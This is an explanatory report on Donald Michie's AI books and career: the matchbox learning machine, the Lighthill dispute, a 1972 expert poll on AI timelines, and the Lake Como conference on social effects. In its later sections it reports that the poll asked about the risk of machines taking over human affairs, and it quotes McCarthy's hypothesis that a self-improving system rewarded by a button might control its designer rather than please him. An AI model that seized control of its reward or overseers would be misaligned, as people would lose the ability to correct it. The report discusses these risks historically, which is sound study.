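# Donald Michie's On Machine Intelligence and The Creative Computer

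## What are the two books, and who was Donald Michie?

Donald Michie (1923–2007) was a British scientist who founded research into machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh in the 1960s. His books on the subject include *On Machine Intelligence*, a collection of his papers published in 1974 and heavily revised in 1986, and *The Creative Computer* (1984), written with Rory Johnston.

The period began badly for artificial intelligence in Britain, with a hostile report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973. By the mid-1980s companies were buying expert systems, which are programs that store human knowledge, use it to give advice and can explain that advice when asked. Michie wrote during both the slump and the boom. He wanted to know how soon machines would match people, how they would affect work and society, and whether people could still understand the knowledge stored in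 the machines.

Michie preferred the name "machine intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and used it for both the field and the ability it studies. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, a *Nature* article that grew out of lectures at University College London, Michie (1973) called the usual term "not an entirely happy one". He described the scientific goal as a systematic theory of intelligent processes "wherever they may be found", whereas the word "artificial" drew attention to the artefacts. The word "machine" may do so just as much, but he used "machine intelligence" in the names of his department, his professorship and a long series of conference volumes.

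### Codes and mice

The same article mentions a view that the field began with Alan Turing's paper *Intelligent Machinery*. Michie had known Turing during the war. He had won a scholarship to read classics at Oxford, and early in 1943 he travelled to Bedford hoping to join a Japanese course for intelligence officers. He had been misinformed about the course, so he trained in cryptography instead, and about six weeks later he was at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. There he worked on Tunny, a German teleprinter cipher, with Turing, the mathematician Max Newman and the statistician I. J. Good. He wrote the *General Report on Tunny* with Good and another colleague, G. Timms, in 1945. More than half a century later, the report was still listed as "in press" in Michie's own bibliography, *List of Publications*, on the website of AIAI, an artificial intelligence institute in Edinburgh.

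The Colossus computers were used against Tunny, a different cipher from the better-known Enigma. The two are easy to confuse, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, mistakenly says in *Donald Michie* that Colossus broke Enigma. Davis was reviewing a 2009 anthology of Michie's writings, not either of the two books discussed here. His review is useful for the outline of Michie's career, but it doesn't show how readers received the earlier books.

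After the war Michie went back to Oxford and took a doctorate in the genetics of mammals. The biology half of the AIAI list has more than fifty entries, many of them written with Anne McLaren, the biologist to whom he was married from 1952 to 1959. In 1954 the couple questioned in *Nature* whether inbred mice were suitable for testing drugs, and they argued that cross-bred mice made better subjects. Most researchers had assumed that inbred mice were suitable, since genetically similar animals ought to respond alike. In 1956 Michie and McLaren published a comparison of how inbred, hybrid and random-bred mice reacted to a narcotic. They also moved fertilised eggs from one mouse to another, and Davis notes that this work laid the basis for techniques in human *in vitro* fertilisation. The list also includes a 1957 report by Michie and D. J. West on an experiment on "telepathy" using television.

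### The matchbox machine

Computers were hard to come by in 1961, so Michie built his best-known learning machine from about 300 matchboxes. He called it MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine. Each box stood for one position that the machine could face in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), with rotations and reflections counted as the same position. The box held coloured beads, and each colour stood for a square where the machine could play next.

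To get a move, Michie found the box for the current position, shook it and tilted it. One bead rolled into a corner at the front, and its colour gave the move. He kept track of the boxes and beads that the machine had used until the game was over. Then he settled accounts:

- After a loss, he took away the bead that had chosen the move, in every box the machine had used.
- After a draw, he put each bead back and added one more of the same colour.
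- After a win, he put each bead back and added three.

Suppose a box holds two beads in each of three colours, so that each move has a one-in-three chance. If the machine plays red and wins, the box then holds five red beads out of nine, and the chance of red next time is 56%. After a draw it would be three in seven, or 43%, and after a loss one in five, or 20%. The machine contained no instructions about lines of three, forks or blocking. Over hundreds of games, the beads for good moves came to outnumber those for bad ones, until the machine played without error.

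This method was crude because the machine had no way to identify which move lost the game, so a sound opening lost a bead even when a later blunder was to blame. Michie reduced the damage by putting more beads in the boxes for earlier moves. The box for the opening move started with four beads of each colour, and the boxes for the machine's later moves started with three, then two, then one. Removing one bead from the opening box hardly changed the odds, but removing one from a last-move box eliminated the losing move altogether. This suited late moves, which were the ones most clearly at fault for a loss. If a box ran empty, the machine resigned.

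The method needs a box for every position, so it works only for very small games. Chess has far too many positions. This is the combinatorial explosion, the growth in possibilities that makes exhaustive search impractical, and much of Michie's later work was about ways around it. One way was to group situations together. In 1968 he and R. A. Chambers published a program called BOXES, which learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. The program divided the possible positions and speeds of the cart and pole into a limited number of regions. It treated each region much like a matchbox, recording how long the pole had stayed up after a push to the left or to the right. Davis counts the pole-balancing work among Michie's best-known achievements. Also in 1968, Michie proposed BOXES as a model of how patterns form in living things.

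### Edinburgh and Glasgow

Davis dates Michie's Edinburgh group to 1963. It began as the Experimental Programming Unit, and by 1967 it was issuing research memoranda as the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, with Michie in charge. Only a handful of places in the world did such work at the time, including Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon.

The department's early work tried several ways of dealing with the explosion. The Graph Traverser, which Michie described with J. E. Doran in 1966, treated a problem as a network of situations joined by possible moves. It scored each situation by how near the goal it seemed to be and explored the most promising ones first, in the hope of not having to examine the rest. With "memo functions", from 1967, a program saved work by keeping a table of answers it had already worked out and checking it before calculating anything again. Programmers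 still use this technique, now called memoization. The Freddy robots followed, and by 1973 they combined a camera, touch, a gripper and planning to assemble objects from their parts.

From the mid-1970s, the titles in the AIAI list shift from robots and general-purpose search to chess endgames, advice, and ways of measuring how much knowledge a program contains. "Expert Systems" appeared in 1980. In 1982, nineteen years after his *Computer Journal* paper "Experiments on the mechanization of game learning", Michie published a second part in the same journal, subtitled "Rule-based learning and the human window". The human window was his name for the range of programs that people can follow, given the limits of their memory and calculation. The matchboxes did not address this concern. A visitor could count the beads in a box to see which move the machine favoured, but would not find a reason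 for the move that could be taught to a child.

In the early 1980s Michie founded the Turing Institute in Glasgow with Peter Mowforth and Tim Niblett, and he left Edinburgh in the middle of the decade. One of the institute's first contracts, in 1984, concerned automatic landing for the Space Shuttle. A program called RuleMaster derived landing rules from examples from a NASA simulator. Michie had high hopes for this method, called computer induction, in which a program derives general rules from classified examples. He worked into his eighties. He and McLaren, long divorced but close again, died in a car crash in July 2007.

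### The books and their reviewers

Michie's *On Machine Intelligence* (1974) is a 199-page hardback with eleven plates, published by Edinburgh University Press in Britain and John Wiley in New York. One bookseller describes its contents as papers that "trace and illuminate the progress towards the goal of the intelligent machine". Michie wrote all of them himself. The book is easily confused with AIAI's *The Machine Intelligence Series*, the conference volumes he edited with various colleagues from 1967 onwards, which contain technical papers by many contributors.

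It is hard to establish which papers went into the first edition, because the AIAI list gives only the book's title, not its contents. "Social aspects of artificial intelligence" and "Expert Systems" are both from 1980, and the papers on the human window are later still, so none of them can have been in the 1974 book. The 1973 *Nature* article and the matchbox papers are early enough that they could have been included, but their dates don't show that they were.

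Ellis Horwood published the second edition of On Machine Intelligence in Chichester in 1986, and it is listed as "revised and expanded". It has four parts, on game playing, robots, the mechanics of cognition, and AI and society. The publisher said that half the text was new, so a reader who dates a passage in it to 1974 has a roughly even chance of being wrong. The date matters because Michie's subject changed so much in those twelve years.

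*The Creative Computer* was a popular book. Viking, a trade publisher, released it in hardback on 18 October 1984 with the subtitle *Machine Intelligence and Human Knowledge*, according to the bookseller's entry for *The Creative Computer* (1984). It had 256 pages, with illustrations and an index, and cost £12.95. A Penguin paperback followed in 1985. The catalogue entry for *The creative computer* lists a twelve-page bibliography, which is long for a popular book. Michie had experience writing for lay readers, as he had been science correspondent of the *Daily Worker*, the British Communist newspaper, for many years.

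William Morrow published *The Creative Computer* in the United States in 1985 as *The Knowledge Machine: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Man*. According to a note in the American edition, which runs to 300 pages, the British original had appeared "in a slightly different form". The new subtitle is more ambitious than the old one. Cataloguers seem to have considered the book's social themes its main interest, since the American edition has a Dewey number for social change and a library record files the 1985 Penguin edition under "Computers and civilization".

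Specialist journals reviewed both books, mostly briefly. Jack Buchanan's notice of *On Machine Intelligence* appeared in October 1974 in the *SIGART Newsletter*, the bulletin of an American society's special interest group on artificial intelligence. The page numbers in dblp's *SIGART Newsletter, Volume 48* (1974) show that it shared a page with reviews of other books, and that an item by Michie on the reorganisation of artificial intelligence at Edinburgh ran a few pages earlier. *On machine intelligence* (1975) is a two-page review in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, and *On Machine Intelligence (Book Review)* (1975) appeared in the *British Journal of Psychology* that February. Sheila Rock wrote about a book of the same title, presumably the second edition, for *Artificial Intelligence* in 1988. *The creative computer, by Donald Michie and Rory Johnston* (1986) reviewed the popular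 book in the *Mathematical Gazette*, the journal of the Mathematical Association. The bibliographic records for these reviews don't include the reviewers' verdicts, so they show that psychologists and mathematicians as well as computer scientists thought the books worth reviewing, but not whether they liked them.

This report takes Michie's arguments from papers he published separately, in *Nature*, the *Computer Journal* and elsewhere, and presents each under the paper in which he made it. Some of these arguments may well be in one or both of the books, but a shared author and subject don't prove that. The report doesn't use the contemporary reviews as a source for Michie's views, and it uses Davis's later review only for facts about his career.

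## How close did Michie think human-level machine intelligence was?

Michie gave no date for human-level machines in "Machines and the Theory of Intelligence", the 1973 *Nature* article that became a chapter of the 1986 edition of *On Machine Intelligence*. He thought that a primitive but complete laboratory model of an intelligent system was "not very far off". He called the time needed to bring such a system up to near-human performance "a topic for separate consideration", and reported other people's guesses about it. His confidence about the laboratory model came from his view of what intelligence consists of, the subject of most of the article.

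### Programs as theories

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure exact enough to turn into a computer program. Michie saw no meaningful distinction any longer between an algorithm for an intelligent function and a theory of that function. Philosophers had long had theories of knowledge, reasoning and learning, but no way to run them. A programmer can run a theory as a program, which will stall or give wrong answers if the theory is vague or mistaken. Physicists usually state their theories as equations because they have mathematical tools for handling them. Michie expected the typical theory of intelligence to be an algorithm, plus any useful theorems about how it behaves.

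Game playing was one of his examples. The standard method for chess is to look some moves ahead, score the positions there and work backwards. Suppose White is choosing between two moves. After move A, Black can reach a position worth 9 points to White or one worth 2. After move B, Black's options are worth 5 and 4. Black will pick the lower number, so A is worth 2 and B is worth 4, and White should play B. If a program can look ahead to the end of the game, the scores are exact and a theorem guarantees the result. In chess it has to stop early and estimate the scores. Many programs had done well by working backwards from estimates, but Michie pointed out that nobody had formally justified the practice.

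Michie distinguished theories of particular subjects from a theory of intelligence. He regarded a program that plays the endgame with two kings and a pawn as a theory of that endgame, and he wanted the general principles behind such programs. A program's success at a task proves that its method works, but not that people use the same method. This limit would matter more to a psychologist than to Michie, who wanted a theory of all intelligent processes.

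### Knowledge against search

Michie called the combinatorial explosion the "natural enemy" of anyone working in artificial intelligence. If a problem offers ten choices at each step and takes ten steps to solve, there are 10<sup>10</sup>, or ten billion, sequences to try. Every further step multiplies the total by ten, so a computer ten times faster can search only one step further in the same time. Stored knowledge helps because a program can use it to rule out most of the possibilities before examining them.

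His clearest case was a puzzle from the American computer scientist John McCarthy. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares, can exactly cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are cut off an 8-by-8 checkerboard. A program that works by trial and error must search an enormous number of arrangements, and Michie invited doubters to imagine the same task on an 80-by-80 board.

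Someone who thinks about the colours can see at once that the task is impossible. Opposite corners have the same colour, so if both missing squares are white, 30 white squares and 32 black ones remain. Each domino must cover one white square and one black, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each. The proof is the same length for the bigger board.

However, a person supplied the crucial fact. The task would be just as impossible on a board of plain squares, but the solver would have to think of colouring them. Michie discussed a similar trick for the game of Nim, and said nobody had yet devised a program that could invent such a helpful way of representing a problem.

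The chemistry program DENDRAL showed that knowledge could also help with practical work. A mass spectrometer breaks up a sample and measures the masses of the pieces, and a chemist has to work out which molecule they came from. The same atoms can join up in many ways, so knowing how many atoms of each element the molecule contains is not enough to identify it. DENDRAL used the data and a stored theory of chemical stability to list the fragments that the molecule must contain and those that it must not. It could then abandon a structure that conflicted with these lists before completing it.

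For di-n-decyl ether, the count of possible structures started at 11,428,365. DENDRAL's knowledge of mass spectra cut this to 22,366, or about one in 500. Another instrument could show the number of methyl groups (carbon atoms with three hydrogens each), which left only one structure. Another ether still had 21 candidates after both steps, and one amine had 1,284,792 after the first. Even so, Michie reported that DENDRAL outperformed postdoctoral chemists at identifying certain classes of compound.

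Knowledge also has to be in a form that a program can use. Michie illustrated this with a toy world devised by his Edinburgh colleague Robin Popplestone. A blind robot hand can be in one of two places, "here" or "there", and it can move between them, pick things up or let go of them. Everything "here" is red, and the robot must get a red thing "there". A person sees the plan immediately: let go of anything in the hand, go "here", pick something up, and go "there".

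A program that reasons by formal logic also needs to know what each action leaves unchanged, for instance that letting go of one object doesn't move the others. Michie wrote that the many extra statements this requires, called frame axioms, made automatic deduction unmanageable even in this tiny world. Programmers could simulate the world directly instead, but simple simulations broke down as the world grew more complicated. Researchers were looking for a way to combine the strengths of logic and simulation.

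### The Moon and the tobacconist

In an earlier *Nature* article Michie had proposed an "Integrated Cognitive System", a single program that would combine the main abilities of an intelligent being. He suggested that a laboratory version would indicate whether the larger goal was feasible. To count as a working model, it would have to be able to:

- form an internal picture of its surroundings that summarises what matters for its task;
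- use that picture to make plans;
- check its surroundings while carrying out a plan, and switch to another branch of the plan when necessary;
- recover when something goes wrong;
- cope with complex and disorderly surroundings;
- accept new goals and work out its own ways of reaching them;
- learn from its successes and failures by revising and extending its internal picture.

The computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon and back did not qualify as artificial intelligence by this standard. Michie called its software an acknowledged masterpiece, but gave it a significant mark only for checking its surroundings. The computer did not need to plan, because programmers had written a routine for every probable situation. He compared these routines to the elaborate reflexes of an insect. Reflexes were enough because simple equations describe everything that matters in a spacecraft's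 environment.

Even a trip to the tobacconist involves too many possible situations for a programmer to write a routine for each in advance. The stairs may be swept, unswept or blocked, the front door open, shut or locked, and the weather bright, dull, wet or windy. These conditions alone give 36 combinations, and they leave out the other people in the street, who are going about their own business. The errand seems easy only because people have practised such things for most of their waking lives. "Every man is a Grandmaster at these tasks," Michie wrote, and he recommended robotics research to correct the belief that they are simple. A robot vehicle exploring Mars would not meet other people, but it would face similar surprises, and he thought it would need all seven abilities.

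How near was the working model in 1973? Michie could find each of the seven abilities in some experimental system, and a few systems had most of them. STRIPS, at the Stanford Research Institute, planned how a robot should push boxes between rooms while keeping a wedge-shaped object out of any room with a box in it. It could repair a failed plan, and it stored successful ones for reuse. The ability that Michie considered central to intelligence, drawing general lessons from particular cases, was also the one that researchers understood least. (Computer induction, his later enthusiasm, was an attempt to supply it.)

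Michie didn't specify how well a machine had to perform on any of the abilities. "Complex and disorderly" could describe a cluttered table or a city street, and a robot that could handle the table might be decades from handling the street. This makes it hard to say whether his forecast of a primitive working model came true.

### The poll of 1972

Michie saw no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress beyond that point, so he offered a sample of opinion. In a 1972 poll, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence were asked how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level. They were also asked when they expected significant industrial spin-off, and when the field and brain research would begin to contribute to each other.

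Michie printed the answers as a graph. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a summary by a project that studies AI forecasts, the answers on human-level intelligence fell into three rough groups, which expected it in 20 years (1992), in 50 years (2022) and in more than 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that the median answer was 50 years. Almost three-quarters of the respondents had chosen dates that had not yet passed when she wrote.

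These answers were cautious for their time. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in the 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* recounts that Michie's Bletchley colleague I. J. Good seems to have expected human-level machines within a few decades of 1959. Grace also found that the 1972 median was further off than the medians of almost all later surveys, which were typically 30 to 40 years away.

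The poll is weak evidence, however. Michie didn't explain who chose the 67 people or how, and AI Impacts could not establish whether he ran the poll himself. There seem to have been only five possible answers, so someone who expected 35 years may have rounded up to 50. Grace counted 63 respondents, and perhaps the other four skipped the question. There is also no second survey to check the poll against. A table in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) appears to show the same poll, though a later collection of AI forecasts counted it as an independent result. Firschein and colleagues' own study asked experts about dates for hypothetical AI products.

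The poll also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of the respondents called the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie didn't say how many people answered or what they understood by a takeover. Still, it's striking that close to half of a group of computer scientists considered the risk substantial or worse in 1972, when most of them thought human-level machines were half a century away. Most respondents also expected that success in the field would enrich human intellectual and cultural life.

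### Lighthill's attack

By the time the *Nature* article appeared, Michie's field was in trouble. James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, had spent two months surveying it for the chairman of the Science Research Council, which funded AI research in Britain. In *Lighthill Report* (1973), a symposium built around his survey, Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues disagreed about whether artificial intelligence was a coherent subject.

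Lighthill saw value in advanced automation, such as machines for industry, and in computer models of the brain and nervous system. He placed a "bridge" category between them called Building Robots, which also included chess programs and general problem solving, and he judged its results deeply disappointing. Chess programs had reached the standard of an experienced amateur after some 25 years. A general-purpose program that could solve problems over a wide field seemed "as remote as ever", mainly because of the combinatorial explosion.

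So Lighthill and Michie agreed about the chief obstacle. They also agreed that programs succeeded when they contained detailed knowledge of their subject, and both cited DENDRAL as an example, but they drew opposite conclusions from this. Lighthill thought that when a chess program relied on human knowledge to judge positions, the intelligence came from people and the computer added only speed and reliability. Michie saw nothing wrong with that, since people also learn much of what they know from others. Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which learned to play far better than Samuel could, gave Michie a good counterexample. But it played only one game, so it didn't settle Lighthill's doubts about generality. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist who defended the field in the symposium, replied that nobody could yet know how far stored knowledge would hold back the combinatorial explosion. That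 was a fair answer to Lighthill, but it didn't support the optimists either.

Lighthill also made fun of predictions by respected scientists, whom he did not name. They had written to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge, and that machines might surpass people by 2000. He reported that the more general view among those who had studied the work was that highly general systems able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge would not arrive in the twentieth century. Most of the people in Michie's poll would have agreed with Lighthill about the date.

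Michie's reply disputed the classification but did not address the forecasts. He argued that robots were test equipment for theories of intelligence, as wind tunnels are for aerodynamics. The bridge between aircraft design and the study of birds is aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels, and he admitted that the equivalent science of intelligence was still "at a primitive stage". He also complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers without asking for their opinions, although the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. These complaints about Lighthill's methods were reasonable, but they did not show that general-purpose programs were any nearer.

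The survey did great damage to the field's standing in Britain, and funding collapsed. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) called the result a "shotgun divorce" between the engineers and the students of the mind. He insisted that the Science Research Council had not commissioned the survey, though people often said it had. He said its chairman had done so personally, after reading a draft of the Council's own review, which recommended more support for machine intelligence. Lighthill's introduction also names the chairman. Michie's accounts of Lighthill's interest in the Edinburgh robot are hard to reconcile. In 1973 he implied that Lighthill had not asked to see the robot work, but in 1990 he wrote that Lighthill had asked to see the robot, though he had not wanted its builders to operate or explain it.

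Michie judged Lighthill's advice by its effects. Lighthill had hoped to free researchers for better work in automation or brain science, but most of those who lost their posts went abroad. Martin Lam, whose article Michie was answering, thought the field was too large worldwide for Lighthill's pessimism to have been self-fulfilling. Michie replied that this was no comfort to Britain, which had lost ten years of investment. The cuts hurt British research badly, but they can't explain why human-level machines did not appear in America, where most of the work was done.

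### The dates now

The most recent forecasts for machines at or above human level are close to the poll's median. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on the AI alone than on the best human team without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is slightly more cautious. In October 2026 he put artificial general intelligence two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

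If the AI Futures Project is right, the people who answered "50 years" in 1972 will have missed by about five years, and those who answered "20 years" by about 35. The accuracy of the 50-year answer may be partly luck, since 50 is a round number and the poll offered few choices. The comparison is also inexact because the poll was about an ordinary adult's intelligence, apparently left undefined, while the AI Futures Project is forecasting systems that beat the best experts.

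Forecasters now also have some of the measurements that Michie lacked. Lifland and colleagues relied most on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Their forecasts still moved sharply. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of AI speeding up progress as much as they now think it has was under 4%. Their definition of expert-level AI covers the automation of all white-collar work, but not physical tasks such as getting down the stairs and out to the tobacconist.

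## What social and economic effects did Michie expect?

Michie expected intelligent machines to make work and leisure more creative, but feared that people would come to depend on systems they could not understand. In August 1970, well before Lighthill's attack, he began asking the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, to pay for a conference on the subject. It was held in June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, the foundation's centre on Lake Como in Italy. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from letters and unpublished papers in the foundation's archive and Michie's own.

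### Five days on Lake Como

Ten men took part. Five worked at universities: Michie, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, Alan Robinson of Syracuse, and John McCarthy and Cordell Green of Stanford. (Powell places McCarthy at MIT, but McCarthy wrote to Michie that April on Stanford stationery.) Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow came from Xerox, Peter Will from IBM and Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric. Michie invited Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, as a "lay assessor".

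Michie insisted that his wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, was a "bona fide member" of the conference. William Olson, who ran the villa, classed her with the other wives as "non-conferees". Green left her out of his outline of the discussions, so nobody can tell what she contributed. Olson thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

Michie had written nothing substantial on the subject himself and relied on a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had helped to found Michie's department. Gregory argued that important social effects can have causes that nobody notices at the time. Horse-drawn buses, for example, had led to poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, where people fell ill. He also argued that whether a machine should act as a judge was a moral question, which nobody could settle by measuring outcomes.

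Gregory didn't attend. Michie took a more numerical approach, giving participants the same questionnaire on the first and last days. Powell identifies it as the survey behind the 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, so Michie probably ran that poll himself.

Green's outline records what the group was afraid of:

- people losing their freedom as machines took over decisions;
- people losing control of systems too complex to understand;
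- automatic networks running cities without regard for human values;
- "political megalomaniacs" using the machines for their own ends;
- democracies becoming tyrannical, with better means of watching, persuading and coercing their citizens;
- countries competing ruthlessly over machine intelligence.

The group also discussed whether people might merge with intelligent computers to form "mixed societies" and listed this among the things that might be good or bad.

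At the end, the participants signed a joint conclusion that computing and automation were already having increasingly important social consequences. But they wanted to wait until machine intelligence had been "developed to any significant degree", and they didn't commit to further work.

### Cities run by computers

Michie described the fear about cities in one paragraph of his 1973 *Nature* article and attributed it to the Serbelloni group. Computers at the time controlled some industrial processes and looked up stored information. Michie expected engineers to extend this kind of computing, without needing a breakthrough, to telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police, banking, insurance, schools and hospitals, and to join the separate networks into "total systems".

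Later, the linked systems would probably become able to plan and make decisions. Michie thought this would come from research on robots for exploring space and the oceans. By then, city dwellers might depend on systems they could no longer fully understand or control.

He gave no example, but suppose the electricity program cuts off one district to protect the rest of the grid. The traffic lights there go out, so the traffic program diverts cars through the next district, and the hospital program sends patients further away to avoid the jams. Every program has done what its designers wanted. Yet an engineer who knows only the electricity program can't explain why an ambulance took an hour, and nobody can switch everything off to find out, because the city would lose its power and telephones.

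No machine in this story is hostile or nearly as intelligent as a person, so the danger could arrive long before the human-level machines discussed in the poll. It may not even require planning programs, since ordinary software can become too complicated to follow once enough of it is connected.

Michie listed three remedies. One was auditing procedures for computer programs. Another was research on programs that could understand other programs, and on systems that could understand whole systems. The third was programs to teach people about the intelligent systems they used.

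He didn't explain how any of these would work. An audit is little use if the program is too big for the auditors to understand. A program-understanding program might help them, but then they would have to trust that program instead. Teaching the users avoids this problem if it succeeds, because they would understand the system themselves. But it also requires the most from the software, which would have to simplify a very complicated system without misleading them.

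In a more political remedy from Green's outline, the state might monitor and control access to large databases to keep them out of the hands of megalomaniacs. This could work against a private citizen or a company, but would do little good if the megalomaniac ran the state. Powell says that the group mostly preferred technical solutions to political ones.

### Factories, artists and hobbyists

In the *Nature* article, Michie first discusses the benefits to manufacturing. Mechanised production had brought what he called a "deadening uniformity of design". A conventional production line makes identical objects because changing the product means changing the machinery. If a machine could work out for itself how to make each new object, a factory could afford to make one-off objects. Michie hoped this kind of automation would restore the variety of human craftsmanship.

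He also expected computers to help artists, composers, writers, architects and mathematicians. With a computer, a hobbyist might do things that seemed "daunting or bizarre" in 1973, such as building a house or publishing their own writings. He thought computer-aided teaching would be valuable to older people who wanted new skills as well as to children.

Green's list included a larger "mental life" for the ordinary citizen, coaching in cultural awareness, and a major, perhaps overwhelming, contribution to the scientific understanding of the universe. Michie's examples are more modest and easier to check. In all of them, the machine gives people abilities they lacked, and people still decide what to make or learn. Michie did not estimate what any of this would cost or who could afford it.

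### Jobs

When Michie described his plans for the conference in April 1971, he listed "displacement from employment" as the first threat, before damage to people's intellectual self-image and military dangers. After that the subject almost disappeared. Powell doesn't include it among the dangers he reports from Green's outline. The *Nature* article looks forward to automated factories without mentioning the people who worked in the old ones. Teaching new skills to older people might have helped those workers, but Michie didn't make that connection.

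In a letter of April 1972, McCarthy gave Michie a reason not to worry, at least about the near future. He wrote that applications of existing knowledge about AI were no different in kind from other advances in productivity. He thought they would matter less to society than home computer terminals and the information services that would come with them. This argument is reasonable for the economy as a whole, but it would not have reassured weavers or typesetters, whose trades had already been through other advances in productivity.

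*The Creative Computer* may contain a fuller economic argument. The public record of a review of the book, *The creative computer, by Donald Michie and Rory Johnston*, has no abstract, so it doesn't show whether the reviewer discussed one.

### Too early to act?

Some members of the Serbelloni group said that 1972 was too early to speculate about social effects. Powell calls this "disingenuous" because they speculated a good deal. They filled in forecasts and drew up a detailed list of dangers, then put off acting on them until some unspecified time when the machines were better.

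She also suspects that worries about money shaped the agenda. In April 1971 Michie planned to discuss only threats, under the title "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher". By the time of the meeting, the title referred to "social implications" and the group's terms of reference covered good applications as well as bad. In between, Michie had learned that Lighthill's survey was likely to cost him funding. He wrote in February 1972 that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it".

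The timing fits Powell's suspicion, though she says only that the Lighthill report might have influenced Michie's priorities. Michie doesn't make this link in any of the letters she quotes. He could also have added the benefits because discussing only threats would have been lopsided. Her point about postponement is stronger because the signed conclusion supports it.

The charge of being disingenuous doesn't fit McCarthy very well, though. In his April letter, two months before the meeting, he had given Michie his reasons for waiting. He wrote that programs could probably become more intelligent than people in every way, but that this depended on fundamental discoveries nobody had made, and those might take five hundred years or only five. By the time researchers understood intelligence well enough to build it, they would know far more about the effects of different policies, and they could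 also ask the machine about them.

McCarthy didn't expect machines to want freedom or power, because somebody would have to take the trouble to program such wishes into them. He thought it easier and better to build programs that tell people how to reach their goals within set limits. He doubted that the conference would be useful and warned, "We may just waste each other's time." He went anyway, and Powell corrects the philosopher Margaret Boden, who wrote that he had refused.

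McCarthy's case for waiting assumed that people would build intelligent machines by first understanding intelligence. In the same letter, he described another possibility, a system that improves itself in ways its makers don't understand, and thought this might be dangerous without precautions. If its designer rewarded it by pressing a button, the machine might find it easier to control the designer than to please him. McCarthy added that existing attempts were too primitive to do any harm.

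This exception has turned out to matter more than the rule. Powell points out that researchers later largely abandoned hand-written symbolic programs for neural networks, which learn from data, and says the group had not considered these methods. McCarthy had at least seen the problem they would pose. Developers can now build a capable system without the understanding that was supposed to come first, so his main reason for postponing policy no longer holds. His argument was risky even in 1972, since he allowed that the wait might be only five years.

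Michie did not want to wait, so he asked for £4,000 to run a two-year study with the same group, although Balfour told him the others showed little support for it. He admitted the group had treated educational and political questions "superficially" at the villa, and he wanted to consult more experts on them. He then tried to hold another conference at Spetsai in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he couldn't find enough money or participants.

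For Spetsai, Michie sought what he called "broadening influences" from outside computer science. He invited Michael Hurst, an Oxford fellow in history and politics, and Shirley Williams, a Labour cabinet minister who later joined the board of his Turing Institute. Michie had left the Communist Party in the 1950s but remained a socialist, and Powell thinks these choices reflected his politics. In 1977 Michie raised social questions at a machine intelligence workshop in Leningrad, where he also argued for cooperation between East and West.

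Sometime between 1973 and 1984, Michie proposed an Edinburgh undergraduate course covering the social side of the subject. The only preliminary reading he recommended was the forecasting study by Firschein and colleagues, so he was still interested in surveys. Few of these plans were carried out, but they show that his interest in social questions outlasted the threat to his funding in 1972. Powell herself says that it would be misleading to group him with the other participants.

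### The quarrel with Weizenbaum

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at MIT, thought researchers like Michie were asking too little of themselves. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) attacked an elite he called the "artificial intelligentsia". RAND's review, *A Computer and Its Man*, summarises the book's purpose as showing that computers ought not to do certain things and researchers ought not to do certain kinds of research. Weizenbaum himself described a broader main point, that no single way of seeing the world, whether scientific, religious or political, is enough to understand it.

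Michie reviewed the book in 1976 and accused Weizenbaum of "demagogy". According to Powell, who quotes the review, Michie believed that reason, the growth of knowledge and the "technological extension of human powers" were on balance forces for good. In 1977 the same journal printed Weizenbaum's three-page reply, *A response to Donald Michie*.

Michie's belief doesn't fully answer the book, because someone can think that science does more good than harm and still want to forbid a few uses of it. But Weizenbaum's position also has a difficulty, because somebody has to decide which research to forbid, usually before anyone knows what it will lead to.

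Michie and Weizenbaum were still arguing in 1984, on a television programme called *Voices*. Tebbutt (1984) called the programme "dreadful" in *Good Data Going Bad*, a column for a computer trade paper. He had found Michie charming in person, but on screen Michie seemed smug and kept interrupting, while Weizenbaum struggled to put his words together. Tebbutt largely sided with Weizenbaum and summarised the case against Michie, using both the debate and Weizenbaum's writings.

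Weizenbaum believed that people were developing technology for its own sake and letting the market determine what survived. Some computer systems had already grown beyond anyone's understanding, and nobody could dismantle them without replacing them. The replacements would be even more advanced, with effects nobody could foresee. He wanted people to ask who would benefit from a new system and who would be its victims.

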